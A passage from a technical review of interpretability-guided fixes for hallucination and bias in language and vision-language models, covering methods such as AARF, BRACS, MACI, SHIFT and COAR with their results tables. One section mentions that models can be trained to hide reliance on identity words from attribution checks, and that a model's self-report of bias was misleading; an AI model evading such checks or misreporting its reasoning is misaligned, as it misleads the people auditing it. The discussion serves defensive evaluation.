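| Both | 0.230 | 0.096 | 29.6 |

The combined repair lowered the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIRs) from 37% to 23%, with a 95% confidence interval for the reduction of 9 to 19 percentage points. But it halved the length of the captions, and the share of real objects they mentioned fell from 78% to 70%. The penalty alone didn't shorten the captions, so shorter captions can't explain its smaller improvement in CHAIRs. Its effect on CHAIRi could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

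### How much of the gain is brevity

To test whether the choice of heads mattered, Sandhu and colleagues trained a control adapter on the same caption pairs but with randomly chosen heads. They matched the number of heads in each layer and excluded the original 32. On a separate set of 200 photographs, the random-head adapter had a CHAIRs of 0.400, about the same as the unmodified model, compared with 0.100 for the selected-head adapter.

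This is good evidence that adapting the selected heads has more effect than adapting random ones. The size of the difference is less reliable, because the same selected-head adapter scored 0.265 on the main 400 photographs, and such a large gap between the two sets is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The control also doesn't establish what the selected heads affect. If the random-head adapter didn't learn to write short captions, part of the difference in CHAIRs would come from caption length.

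Sandhu and colleagues gave each method the same limit on new tokens to account for length. They included two methods that need no training. SPIN suppresses heads that give the image little attention, reselecting them at each step, and VCD compares predictions for the original image and a distorted one. The table gives CHAIRs, with the average number of words in brackets.

| Token limit | None | SPIN | VCD | Adapter and penalty |
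|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.280 (49.5) | 0.303 (48.8) | 0.290 (48.8) | 0.215 (27.9) |
| 80 | 0.365 (60.8) | 0.368 (58.4) | 0.385 (60.4) | 0.230 (29.6) |
| 128 | 0.513 (84.2) | 0.475 (78.2) | 0.510 (84.0) | 0.215 (43.7) |

The combined repair has the lowest CHAIRs at every token limit, and its advantage over the unmodified model grows from 23% at 64 tokens to 58% at 128. SPIN helps only at 128 tokens, and VCD has almost no effect on CHAIRs at that limit. Sandhu and colleagues limit their conclusion about SPIN and VCD to their own set-up.

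Captions still differ in length under the same token limit, however. The lengths are closer when the unmodified model is limited to 64 tokens (49.5 words per caption) and the repaired model to 128 (43.7 words). In that comparison, CHAIRs falls from 0.280 to 0.215 (23%) and CHAIRi from 0.107 to 0.092 (14%), compared with reductions of 38% and 39% in the main test. The comparison is imperfect because the 64-token limit cuts captions off before they are finished, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement in the main test came from shorter captions.

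When the limit rose from 80 to 128 tokens, the share of the repaired model's captions with an invented object fell from 0.230 to 0.215. That can't happen if the model always picks the most probable token, because a higher limit can then only add words to a caption. The runs probably differed in some other setting, which makes small differences in the table unreliable.

### Heads that copy and blocks that remember

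When a model answers from retrieved passages, the evidence is text, so reducing attention to text in general could do harm. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied answers that contradict accurate, relevant passages or add claims those passages don't support. They suspected that the model relied too little on the passages and too much on what it had memorised, and devised a score for its reliance on each.

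The external context score measures how closely a new token matches what a head reads in the passages. It takes the tenth of the passage tokens that receive the most attention from the head, averages their final-layer vectors and computes the cosine similarity with the new token's final-layer vector. The parametric knowledge score measures how much an MLP block changes the prediction. It translates the residual stream into word probabilities before and after the block and computes the distance between them:

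$$P_t^{l} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(x_t^{l,\mathrm{mid}})\,\|\,q(x_t^{l+1})\big)$$

where $q$ gives the word probabilities and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Neither score is exact. An MLP block may change a prediction by processing the passages better, without adding anything from memory, and Sun and colleagues describe both scores as proxies.

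In Llama-2-7B-chat (2023), 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The heads with the largest differences were often copying heads, whose weights cause them to reproduce the tokens they attend to. MLP blocks in the later layers changed the prediction more for hallucinated answers than for truthful ones.

To test for causation, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers, then did the same to neighbouring heads in the same layers. They also multiplied the outputs of five late MLP blocks by ten and compared the effect with that of nearby blocks. In both tests, disturbing the selected components reduced the probability of truthful answers more than disturbing their neighbours did. These results show that the selected components matter for truthful answers, but not that the opposite changes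 would correct hallucinated answers.

GPT-4o judged that the copying heads attended to the relevant passage in 77.5% of hallucinated cases, so the model seems to have lost the information afterwards. This is a reason to strengthen the heads' outputs, since redirecting their attention would help only in the remaining cases.

Their mitigation, AARF (Add Attention Reduce FFN), first combines the two scores into an estimate of hallucination for each token:

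$$\mathcal{H}_t = \alpha\sum_{l \in F} P_t^{l} - \beta\sum_{(l,h) \in A} E_t^{l,h}$$

Here $F$ is the set of selected MLP blocks, $A$ is the set of copying heads and $E$ is the external context score. If $\mathcal{H}_t$ exceeds a threshold, AARF multiplies the outputs of the copying heads by one constant and those of the MLP blocks by another. The constants were 5 and 0.2 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers with human annotations, and 2 and 0.5 on a second collection.

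Suppose a selected head adds 0.4 to the logit of the correct date, and a selected MLP block adds 3.0 to the logit of a date the model memorised. Multiplying the head's output by 5 and the MLP block's by 0.2 changes these contributions to 2.0 and 0.6, so the correct date moves ahead. These figures cover only the direct effects, and later components also respond to both changes.

The token-level score was a moderately accurate detector, with an AUC on RAGTruth of 0.73 for Llama-2-7B and 0.82 for Llama-2-13B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AARF therefore acts on an unreliable signal. GPT-4o judged its answers more truthful than the unmodified models' answers "to a certain extent", and this pairwise comparison is the only evidence that AARF works. Sun and colleagues did not apply the same multipliers to random heads and blocks, so part of the improvement could come from weakening MLP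 blocks in general.

The intervention is also more specific in some models than in others. For token-level detection on RAGTruth, the best settings used one copying head and ten MLP blocks in Llama-2-7B, but three heads and 30 of the 32 MLP blocks in Llama-3-8B (2024). If AARF uses the same sets, as its description implies, it weakens nearly every MLP block in Llama-3-8B.

AARF also assumes that the retrieved passages are right. In the earlier example, passages A and B both state the wrong date. Strengthening the heads that copy that date, while weakening any stored knowledge of the correct one, would make the error more likely.

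### Heads that drive hallucination and heads that resist it

A user's question can also contain the false claim. If someone asks what colour the oven is in a photograph that has no oven, the model may name a colour instead of pointing out the mistake. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched five open models with seven or eight billion parameters for the heads involved in such errors.

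They ran each model twice on the same image, once with a misleading question and once with a neutral one. With $y_h$ for the answer that follows the false claim and $y_f$ for the correct answer, they measured the model's preference for the error as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p(y_h \mid x) - \log p(y_f \mid x)$$

They then patched each head with its output from the neutral run and scored the head by how much $\mathcal{L}$ fell. A positive score means the head had been driving the hallucination, and a negative score means it had been counteracting it. For example, if $\mathcal{L}$ is 1.2 with the misleading question, a patch that lowers it to 0.9 gives the head a score of +0.3, and one that raises it to 1.4 gives −0.2.

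All five models had both driving and resisting heads. On average, the driving heads' scores added up to 1.51 times those of the resisting heads. Resistance was more concentrated. The top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of their total, compared with 14.0% for the top five driving heads. The driving heads were identified more consistently. When Jiang and colleagues split their 256 examples in half, the two lists of the top 30 driving heads overlapped by 79.6%, and the lists of resisting heads by 64.7%.

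On 500 new examples, switching off the driving heads reduced hallucination in every model, and switching off the resisting heads increased it. Switching off the same number of random heads barely changed the rates. The driving heads also contributed to false claims about an object's attributes or its relation to other objects, although Jiang and colleagues had found them using only claims about which objects were present. In Qwen3-VL-8B (2025), for example, switching them off lowered hallucination about attributes from 55.7% to 44.3%.

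Methods that remove whatever seems active during an error can also remove heads that resist the error, which makes it more frequent. These resisting heads can be strongly active because the model is detecting the conflict. A signed causal score distinguishes them from heads that drive the error, but activation size does not.

### When to intervene

After choosing the heads, a developer still has to decide whether to change them for every token, only for some tokens or only for some inputs. Simhi and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers that a model gives despite having the correct knowledge (WACK), which they separated from cases in which the model didn't know the answer. On text questions, steering only when an example seemed to need it was more robust than steering every time.

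Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that in LLaVA, adaptive deactivation preserved more caption quality for a given reduction in hallucination than removing the text attention of the same number of heads at every step. With adaptive deactivation, a head that must attend to "two white" to help produce "sinks" keeps its access to the text unless its total text attention exceeds the threshold.

*Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (Jana, Mittal and Singh, 2026) argues that correcting a model at every step harms the steps at which it was already using the image well. In one example, LLaVA correctly described people flying kites in a park, but PAI, a method that increases image attention at every step, introduced a giraffe statue and a boat. In another, PAI made a caption about a bathroom repetitive. These two examples show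 that such harm can occur, but not how often.

They measured attention more systematically, sorting about 3,000 object words from 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions into nine groups by how strongly the model attended to the image at each word. About 28% of the words in the lowest group were hallucinated, compared with 9% to 12% in the groups with more attention. Most words in the lowest group were still correct, so intervening on every word in that group would disturb many good predictions.

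Their method, BRACS, computes an attention score $h_l$ in each of layers 12 to 27. The score averages the heads' raw attention to the image before the softmax. If it is at or above a threshold $\tau$, nothing happens. Otherwise, BRACS adds the smallest change to the residual stream that would bring the score up to $\tau$:

$$\delta = \frac{\max(0,\, \tau - h_l)}{\lVert \nabla h_l \rVert^2}\, \nabla h_l$$

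Suppose the score is −6, the threshold is −5 and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), using two dimensions for simplicity. The squared length of the gradient is 0.25, so the change to the state is (1.2, 1.6), which raises the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, to the threshold. If the score were −5.5, the change would be half as large. Because the score is linear in the state, this calculation needs no backward pass, and BRACS keeps 80% of normal decoding speed.

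A higher raw score doesn't guarantee the image a larger share of attention, because the same change can also raise the scores of text tokens. BRACS lowered LLaVA's CHAIRs from 47.8 to 40.0 and reduced the share of real objects mentioned only from 78.9% to 77.3%. PAI had a CHAIRs of 44.3 and mentioned 75.0% of real objects, while SPIN had a CHAIRs of 43.2 and mentioned 73.7%. On Qwen-VL-Chat (2023) with ordinary decoding, however, SPIN had a lower CHAIRs than BRACS (31.0 versus 40.8), although it mentioned fewer real objects. The methods differ in what they change as well as when they change it, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selective timing.

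Jiang and colleagues switched off the same driving heads in two ways, which allows a cleaner comparison. Their conditional method, MACI, trains a small classifier to detect misleading questions from the activity of the resisting heads, and switches off the driving heads only if the classifier detects a conflict. The table gives the percentage of misleading questions on which each model followed the false claim, and its accuracy on neutral questions.

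| Model | Hallucination, no change | Hallucination, always off | Hallucination, MACI | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, MACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (2024) | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-7B (2023) | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

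Intervening only when the classifier detected a conflict made the repair slightly less effective on misleading questions in every model, because the classifier missed some of them. Selective intervention should help on neutral questions, where MACI mostly leaves the model alone. But Jiang and colleagues give no matching accuracy for the version that always intervenes, so the table shows the loss in effectiveness but not the benefit. LLaVA-7B's accuracy still fell by 6.5 points with MACI, which they attribute to possible false alarms or to driving heads that also serve other functions.

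The strength of an intervention can vary too. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) adds a direction to the residual stream in selected layers and sets its strength for each token according to how much the next-token probabilities differ with and without the image. According to the paper, a fixed strength disturbs tokens for which the image hardly matters.

This trigger differs from the one in BRACS, which acts when attention to the image is low. If LLaVA writes "oven" because kitchens usually have one, removing the photograph may barely change the prediction. A rule that steers most where the image has the largest influence could then do little to correct the error. The right trigger, like the right site, depends on the cause of the error.

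### Choosing layers instead of heads

Steering usually acts on a whole layer, and many methods steer every layer equally. *Revis* (2026) selects a single layer. Using 100 calibration images, it starts from the last layer and works backwards until correct and hallucinated answers produce different internal states. The test is quick, but steering a layer where an error is easy to detect won't necessarily prevent the error.

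Dang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Locate-then-Sparsify*, use ablation instead. They switch off each head in a layer separately, measure how much less probable the hallucinated token becomes, and add up the results:

$$s_l = \sum_{h} \log \frac{P(y)}{P_{\setminus h}(y)}$$

For captions, they average this score over the words of a hallucinated sentence, giving more weight to the invented objects, to later words and to cues such as "additional". They calculated the scores from 200 examples. Layers that score below half the average receive no steering, and the others receive

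$$\lambda_l = \lambda\,(1 + \tilde{s}_l)$$

where $\lambda$ is the original strength and the $\tilde{s}_l$ are the remaining scores, scaled to sum to one. If 20 layers remain, $\tilde{s}_l$ averages 0.05, so a typical layer receives only 5% more steering than before. Most of the method's effect must therefore come from leaving out the low-scoring layers.

Dang and colleagues applied this to two existing steering methods, Nullu and VTI. The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Recall is the percentage of real objects that the captions mention.

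| Steering | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | Caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 13.9 | 77.2 | 98.0 |
| Nullu, standard | 50.2 | 13.7 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| Nullu, selected layers | 46.8 | 13.5 | 76.6 | 93.2 |
| VTI, standard | 47.4 | 13.9 | 76.2 | 88.9 |
| VTI, selected layers | 35.8 | 11.9 | 75.4 | 82.2 |

The Nullu result is smaller but more convincing, because caption length and recall hardly changed. With VTI, selecting layers also shortened the captions by about 8%. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that VTI changes how likely the end-of-caption token is relative to other words, so some of VTI's gain may come from ending captions earlier. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), selecting layers lowered CHAIRs from 27.4 to 23.8 with Nullu, but only from 25.5 to 24.8 with VTI.

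The cut-off also affects the result. With Nullu on LLaVA, excluding layers below 0.3 times the average score gave a CHAIRs of 49.5, compared with 46.8 at 0.5, 47.6 at 0.7 and 49.1 at 0.9. Dang and colleagues also tried setting the cut-off separately for each example, which let the number of steered layers vary. This gave 46.7, practically the same as with the fixed cut-off, so they kept the simpler version.

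## Mitigation through weights and training

Retraining LLaVA's heads with LoRA changed the model permanently. A developer can also make permanent changes by adding an attribution to the training objective, so that the model learns to rely less on a chosen input, or by using the attribution to decide which internal components to remove.

### Penalising attribution during training

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) had people mark the inputs that should not affect a prediction, then penalised the model for being sensitive to them. Let $y_{nk}$ be 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ the predicted probability of that class, and $A_{nd}$ 1 if someone has marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant. With $\theta_i$ for the model's weights, the loss is

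$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, the middle term sums the squared gradients at the marked inputs, and the last term discourages large weights. Suppose a classifier decides whether a photograph contains an oven, and a developer has marked the kitchen counter as irrelevant. A counter pixel with a gradient of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, while a gradient of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so training mostly reduces the classifier's dependence on the counter pixels that influence it most.

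Where the output is flat, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, even if the output still depends on the input. Integrated gradients would detect this dependence, but the method needs many gradients per example, and training has to differentiate through all of them. A 2022 study of machine translation nevertheless used integrated gradients to reduce hallucination.

### Three uses of an explanation in hate-speech detection

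A hate-speech classifier may label a comment as toxic merely because it mentions Muslims or women. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether input attributions can be used to detect such biased predictions, select the fairest of several models, and reduce bias during training. They used two collections of online comments and four models: BERT (2018), RoBERTa (2019), Llama-3.2-3B (2024) and Qwen3-4B (2025).

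To measure bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words that identify a group and checked how much the prediction changed. With $G$ for the set of groups, $g$ for the group in the comment, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label and $x^{(g')}$ for the comment rewritten to mention group $g'$, the individual unfairness is

$$U(x) = \Big|\,p(\hat{y} \mid x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} p(\hat{y} \mid x^{(g')})\Big|$$

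If a model gives a comment about a Muslim neighbour a 70% probability of being toxic, but gives the same comment 60% when the neighbour is Christian and 62% when the neighbour is Jewish, the unfairness is 9 percentage points, which is the difference between 70% and the average of the other two.

Wang and colleagues then scored the identity words with 14 variants of common attribution methods and checked whether higher scores went with greater unfairness. Several methods did well, with deletion working best for BERT and the length of the gradient vector at the identity word working best for Qwen3-4B. Averaging the entries of that vector was much less informative, which they attribute to the difficulty of correctly estimating the direction of a word's effect.

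The table compares the gradient with Qwen3-4B's own judgement on about 4,000 predictions, in a test of racial bias. The unfairness figures are averages.

| How the researchers flagged predictions | Number flagged | Unfairness, flagged | Unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the model whether it had relied on bias | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Asked for the five words behind the prediction, then looked for identity words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
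| Took the half with the largest gradients | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

The model's self-assessment was misleading, because the few predictions it labeled as biased were fairer than the rest. The gradient separated fairer predictions from less fair ones well. However, this use of the gradient requires a list of identity words, and a developer with such a list could replace the words and measure the unfairness directly. For race, where the study compared two groups, that takes one extra run per comment. Attribution would be more useful for finding a bias that nobody had thought to list.

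Attributions were unreliable for choosing between models. Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of each encoder model, most of them trained with existing methods for reducing bias, and four ways of prompting each of the other two models. Ranking these candidates by how much they relied on identity words did not consistently reproduce their ranking by unfairness on new comments, and it identified the fairest candidate less often than a random ranking would. Measuring unfairness directly on a validation set worked better and usually took less computation. The researchers suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how the attribution method scores it, so that scores are comparable only within a model.

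For training, they added a penalty on the attribution of identity words:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness on a validation set. The penalty consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in the false negative rate, the share of toxic comments the model misses. Other fairness measures improved for some kinds of bias, often with little or no loss of accuracy. Penalising attention worked well in BERT. In RoBERTa, penalising the effect of deletion reduced bias the most but often lowered accuracy more.

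Methods that use no attribution had more uneven effects. Training BERT on copies of comments with the groups swapped cut the average unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50, but widened the gap in false negative rates from 10.0 to 18.5 points. The results for the attribution penalty look more balanced, but Wang and colleagues chose a separate model for each measure of fairness, so the improvements may not occur together in one model.

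A model trained with such a penalty might also learn to lower its attribution scores while remaining biased. Research in 2020 showed that developers can deliberately train models to do this. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models trained with the penalty. Deletion and most scores based on the length of the gradient vector still identified biased predictions. Attention became much less informative, especially in models trained to reduce attention to identity words. So it is safer to check a repaired model with a different attribution method from the one used in training, and to measure its bias directly.

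### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

An attribution penalty requires someone to know in advance which inputs should not matter. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) for cases where nobody knows this. They tested it on a classifier that had learned to use gender to predict a person's profession.

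The classifier used short biographies to classify each person as a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. This made gender a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in training but is irrelevant to the task. A separate test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses showed whether the classifier had learned to detect gender or profession.

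The classifier was a linear model that took its input from Pythia-70M, a small language model from 2023. Marks and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the model's attention and MLP blocks and on its residual stream. An SAE splits an internal state $\mathbf{x}$ into features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

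Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active it is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Ablating a feature sets its $f_i$ to zero and leaves everything else in place, including the error. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much ablating each feature would change the classifier's loss on the biased training data. Marks and colleagues used a version of integrated gradients with ten steps, which they found more accurate than attribution patching in the early layers.
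2. Keep the features with large effects. These form the circuit, which contained 67 features.
3. Have a person inspect each feature, looking at the text that activates it most and the words whose probability changes most when it is ablated. The person judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
4. Ablate those 55 features every time the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data, with the features still ablated.

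One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so the person removed it. They kept another because it responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

Retraining on the biased data doesn't simply bring the problem back, because the ablation removes most of the information about gender and leaves the classifier with mostly information about profession. The ablation doesn't change the language model's weights, so the repair lasts only if the developer builds it into the finished classifier.

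The table gives percentages on the balanced set. Profession accuracy should be high. Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender, and it should be close to 50%. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
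| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Judging by its first two figures, the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses, because it had learned to predict gender. After SHIFT with retraining, these accuracies were about 95% and 91%.

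The concept bottleneck is an alternative that needs no balanced data. It represents each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and the classifier trains on those similarities. It did fairly well, although someone had to choose suitable keywords.

Two other rows report what Marks and colleagues call skylines, for which they selected 55 components using gender labels on the balanced set. SHIFT is not allowed to use these labels. Ablating the 55 neurons with the largest effect on gender accuracy helped much less than SHIFT. Ablating 55 SAE features selected the same way matched SHIFT's profession accuracy but gave lower accuracy on the worst group (62.9% compared with 76.0%). A feature can strongly affect gender predictions and still carry information about profession, which may explain why the person's choices were better.

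None of these comparisons includes ablating 55 features chosen at random from the circuit. Because SHIFT removed 55 of 67 features, a random selection of the same size would include about 45 of the features it removed and about 10 of the 12 it kept. This control would therefore mainly test the value of keeping those 12 features. Choosing them was the person's contribution, which the skyline only partly measures.

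SHIFT also depends on features that people can understand. Marks and colleagues asked raters to score how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The features with the largest effects on the profession classifier averaged 81.5, while the corresponding neurons averaged 36.0. The researchers abandoned a version of SHIFT that used neurons because nobody could tell which ones to remove. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, but even they tended to label features by topic and overlook grammar. For example, a rater might call a feature "politics" when it responds to plural nouns. In SHIFT, such a mistake could lead a person to remove a feature the task needs.

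### Whether the biography test needed features at all

The biographies may have been too easy a test for SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports further experiments with Pythia-70M. Ten of the 55 features come from an SAE placed after the model converts words into vectors and before any layer processes them. Ablating only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, without retraining. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. So most of the improvement for the worst group came from features that could do little more than recognise individual words.

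Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, then training a classifier on the model's first layer, gave practically the same accuracy as SHIFT with retraining, without using SAEs. Accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group. But the same deletion with a classifier on layer 4, the layer Marks and colleagues had used, gave an overall accuracy of only 86.5%.

Deleting the words was easy because the experimenter already knew that gender was the problem. SHIFT is meant for developers who don't know the problem in advance. But the circuit contained many features that detect gendered pronouns and names, so a developer who inspected it could have learned which words to delete and then changed the training data instead of the model. The diagnosis would have been useful even though ablating features was unnecessary.

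The post concludes that SHIFT needs harder tests, not that it is a bad method. It suggests testing whether SHIFT can improve a classifier that detects deception, or find and remove the features that lead a reward model to prefer flattery. Neither deception nor flattery can be identified by a short list of words, so deleting words would be unlikely to work.

### Automating the person's decision

Inspecting 67 features by hand is feasible, but a larger model may have thousands of candidates. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated the choice of which features to ablate, turning SHIFT into a benchmark for SAEs. A language model judged whether each of the 50 features ranked most relevant to the spurious signal was interpretable, and those that passed were ablated. This improved biased classifiers built on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

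The language model's judgement made fairly little difference. Scores with and without it correlated at 0.81, and most of the features selected for their link to the spurious signal passed the check. A faster method that uses no language model was also a good approximation. It is convenient for comparing SAEs, but it removes much of what made SHIFT distinctive. If the ranking already uses information about the spurious signal, somebody must have identified that signal beforehand.

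The same is true of *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which trained specialised SAEs to capture rarer concepts. Instead of asking a person which features to ablate, it ranked them by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set and tried ablating between 1 and 200. With retraining, the specialised SAEs reached a profession accuracy of 93.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 89.5%, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for general-purpose SAEs, so specialisation added very little on this task. A developer who has balanced labels could also train on them directly, which gave 93.0% and 91.9% in Marks and colleagues' experiments.

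*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which trains a linear classifier on the SAE features of a single layer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. A person still inspects the features with the largest weights and removes those related to gender. In tests on models up to Gemma-2-9B (2024), CircuitLasso was about as accurate as SHIFT while using fewer features and much less computation.

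CircuitLasso ranks features by how well they predict the label, whereas SHIFT uses attribution to estimate the effect of ablating them. The better ranking may depend on the bias. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-9B, aiming to remove stereotypes about demographic groups without making the model worse at recognising those groups. Choosing features by attribution worked for race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise names. For stereotypes about education, choosing features by correlation was more effective. A developer would therefore do well to try both rankings and measure how each ablation affects the abilities the model should keep.

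### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features from a model that has already learned to rely on them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes them while the model is learning. The developer first identifies directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, then removes these directions during fine-tuning. For a single direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, the change to a state $\mathbf{h}$ is

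$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

If $\mathbf{h}$ is (3, 4) and $\mathbf{v}$ is (0.6, 0.8), the state lies entirely along the unwanted direction and becomes (0, 0). If $\mathbf{h}$ is (4, −3), it has no component in that direction and stays the same. Training can't reduce the loss by using information in the removed direction, so the weights have to fit the data in some other way. After training, the developer can use the new weights without removing the direction.

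The choice of direction is critical because training can use any other directions that represent the same concept, and the model may learn the intended task less well if the chosen direction also carries useful information. The Alignment Forum post calls this method's results promising and its test data more complex than the biographies, but describes the settings as still fairly artificial.

### Modelling the effect of many ablations at once

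SHIFT estimates each feature's effect separately, which can miss components that compensate for each other. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, instead ablated many components together. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), is similar to ContextCite but deletes parts of the model instead of sentences from the context.

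For each example, COAR ablates random sets of components, usually 5% or 10% of the total, and measures the correct-class margin. This is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit of any other label, so a positive margin means the model is right. COAR then fits a linear model to these measurements. Its weight $w_j$ estimates how much component $j$ adds to the margin.

Suppose the model gets an image wrong with a margin of −0.8, and three components have weights of −0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. Ablating all three should raise the margin from −0.8 to 0.1, which is just enough to correct the answer.

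Shah and colleagues tested these predictions on new random ablations. They used a ResNet-50, a 2015 image classifier design with 22,720 convolutional filters (small pattern detectors), and ablated 5% of the filters at a time. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured margins, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone. COAR requires a lot of computation, with 100,000 ablations used for each example, although a fifth to a half as many still gave good results.

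To correct a recurring error, one must find components that harm the affected examples in particular. COAR-Edit, the editing method built on COAR, compares each component's average weight on a target set $T$, where the model does badly, with its average on a reference set $R$ of other examples:

$$\tau_j = \frac{\mu_j(T) - \mu_j(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_j^2(R)/|R|}}$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are the mean and variance of $w_j$ over each set. Suppose each set has 25 examples and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both. A component whose average $w_j$ is −0.3 on the target set scores about −2.1 if its average on the reference set is 0, and zero if that average is also −0.3. COAR-Edit permanently zeroes the weights of the components with the most negative scores. Subtracting the reference mean serves the same purpose as the contrastive score for LLaVA's attention heads, which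 compared hallucinated words with correct ones.

Shah and colleagues first corrected individual mistakes. By zeroing three filters, they changed a ResNet-50's answer for one image from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They could fix every mistake in the ImageNet validation set with a separate edit, at a median loss of overall accuracy of at most 0.2%. However, each edit uses the correct answer for the image it fixes, which limits the method's usefulness. The pen edit also had its largest effects, both good and bad, on images with similar features, such as those of other pen-like objects. Average accuracy can therefore hide new errors on images similar to the corrected one.

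Their other experiments dealt with recurring errors. Waterbirds combines pictures of birds with backgrounds of land or water, so a classifier may learn to use the background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and a classifier of hair colour may learn to rely on gender. The researchers also added a blue square to half of the training images of aeroplanes, which led a classifier to mistake other images with the square for aeroplanes. The last test used CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text and often misidentifies an object with a misleading word attached to it.

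| Problem | Model | Components removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | ResNet-50 | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| CelebA, worst group | ResNet-50 | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Images with the planted square | ResNet-18 | 25 | 37% | 84% |
| Objects with computer-generated labels | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 | 51% | 89% |
| Objects with real labels | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 300 | 54% | 86% |

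These are large improvements for changing about 1% of the components or fewer, without further training. On CelebA, however, accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by 5%. The correlation with gender had helped the classifier on most images, so removing it raised accuracy for the worst group but lowered it for some of the others. On Waterbirds, average accuracy did not fall.

Shah and colleagues chose which CLIP components to edit using only 15 pairs of images, with and without computer-generated text, and the same edit also worked on photographs of real labels. This would be expected if the edit had weakened a general tendency to read words in images, so it is better evidence that the edit fixed the cause of the errors than correcting a single image would be.

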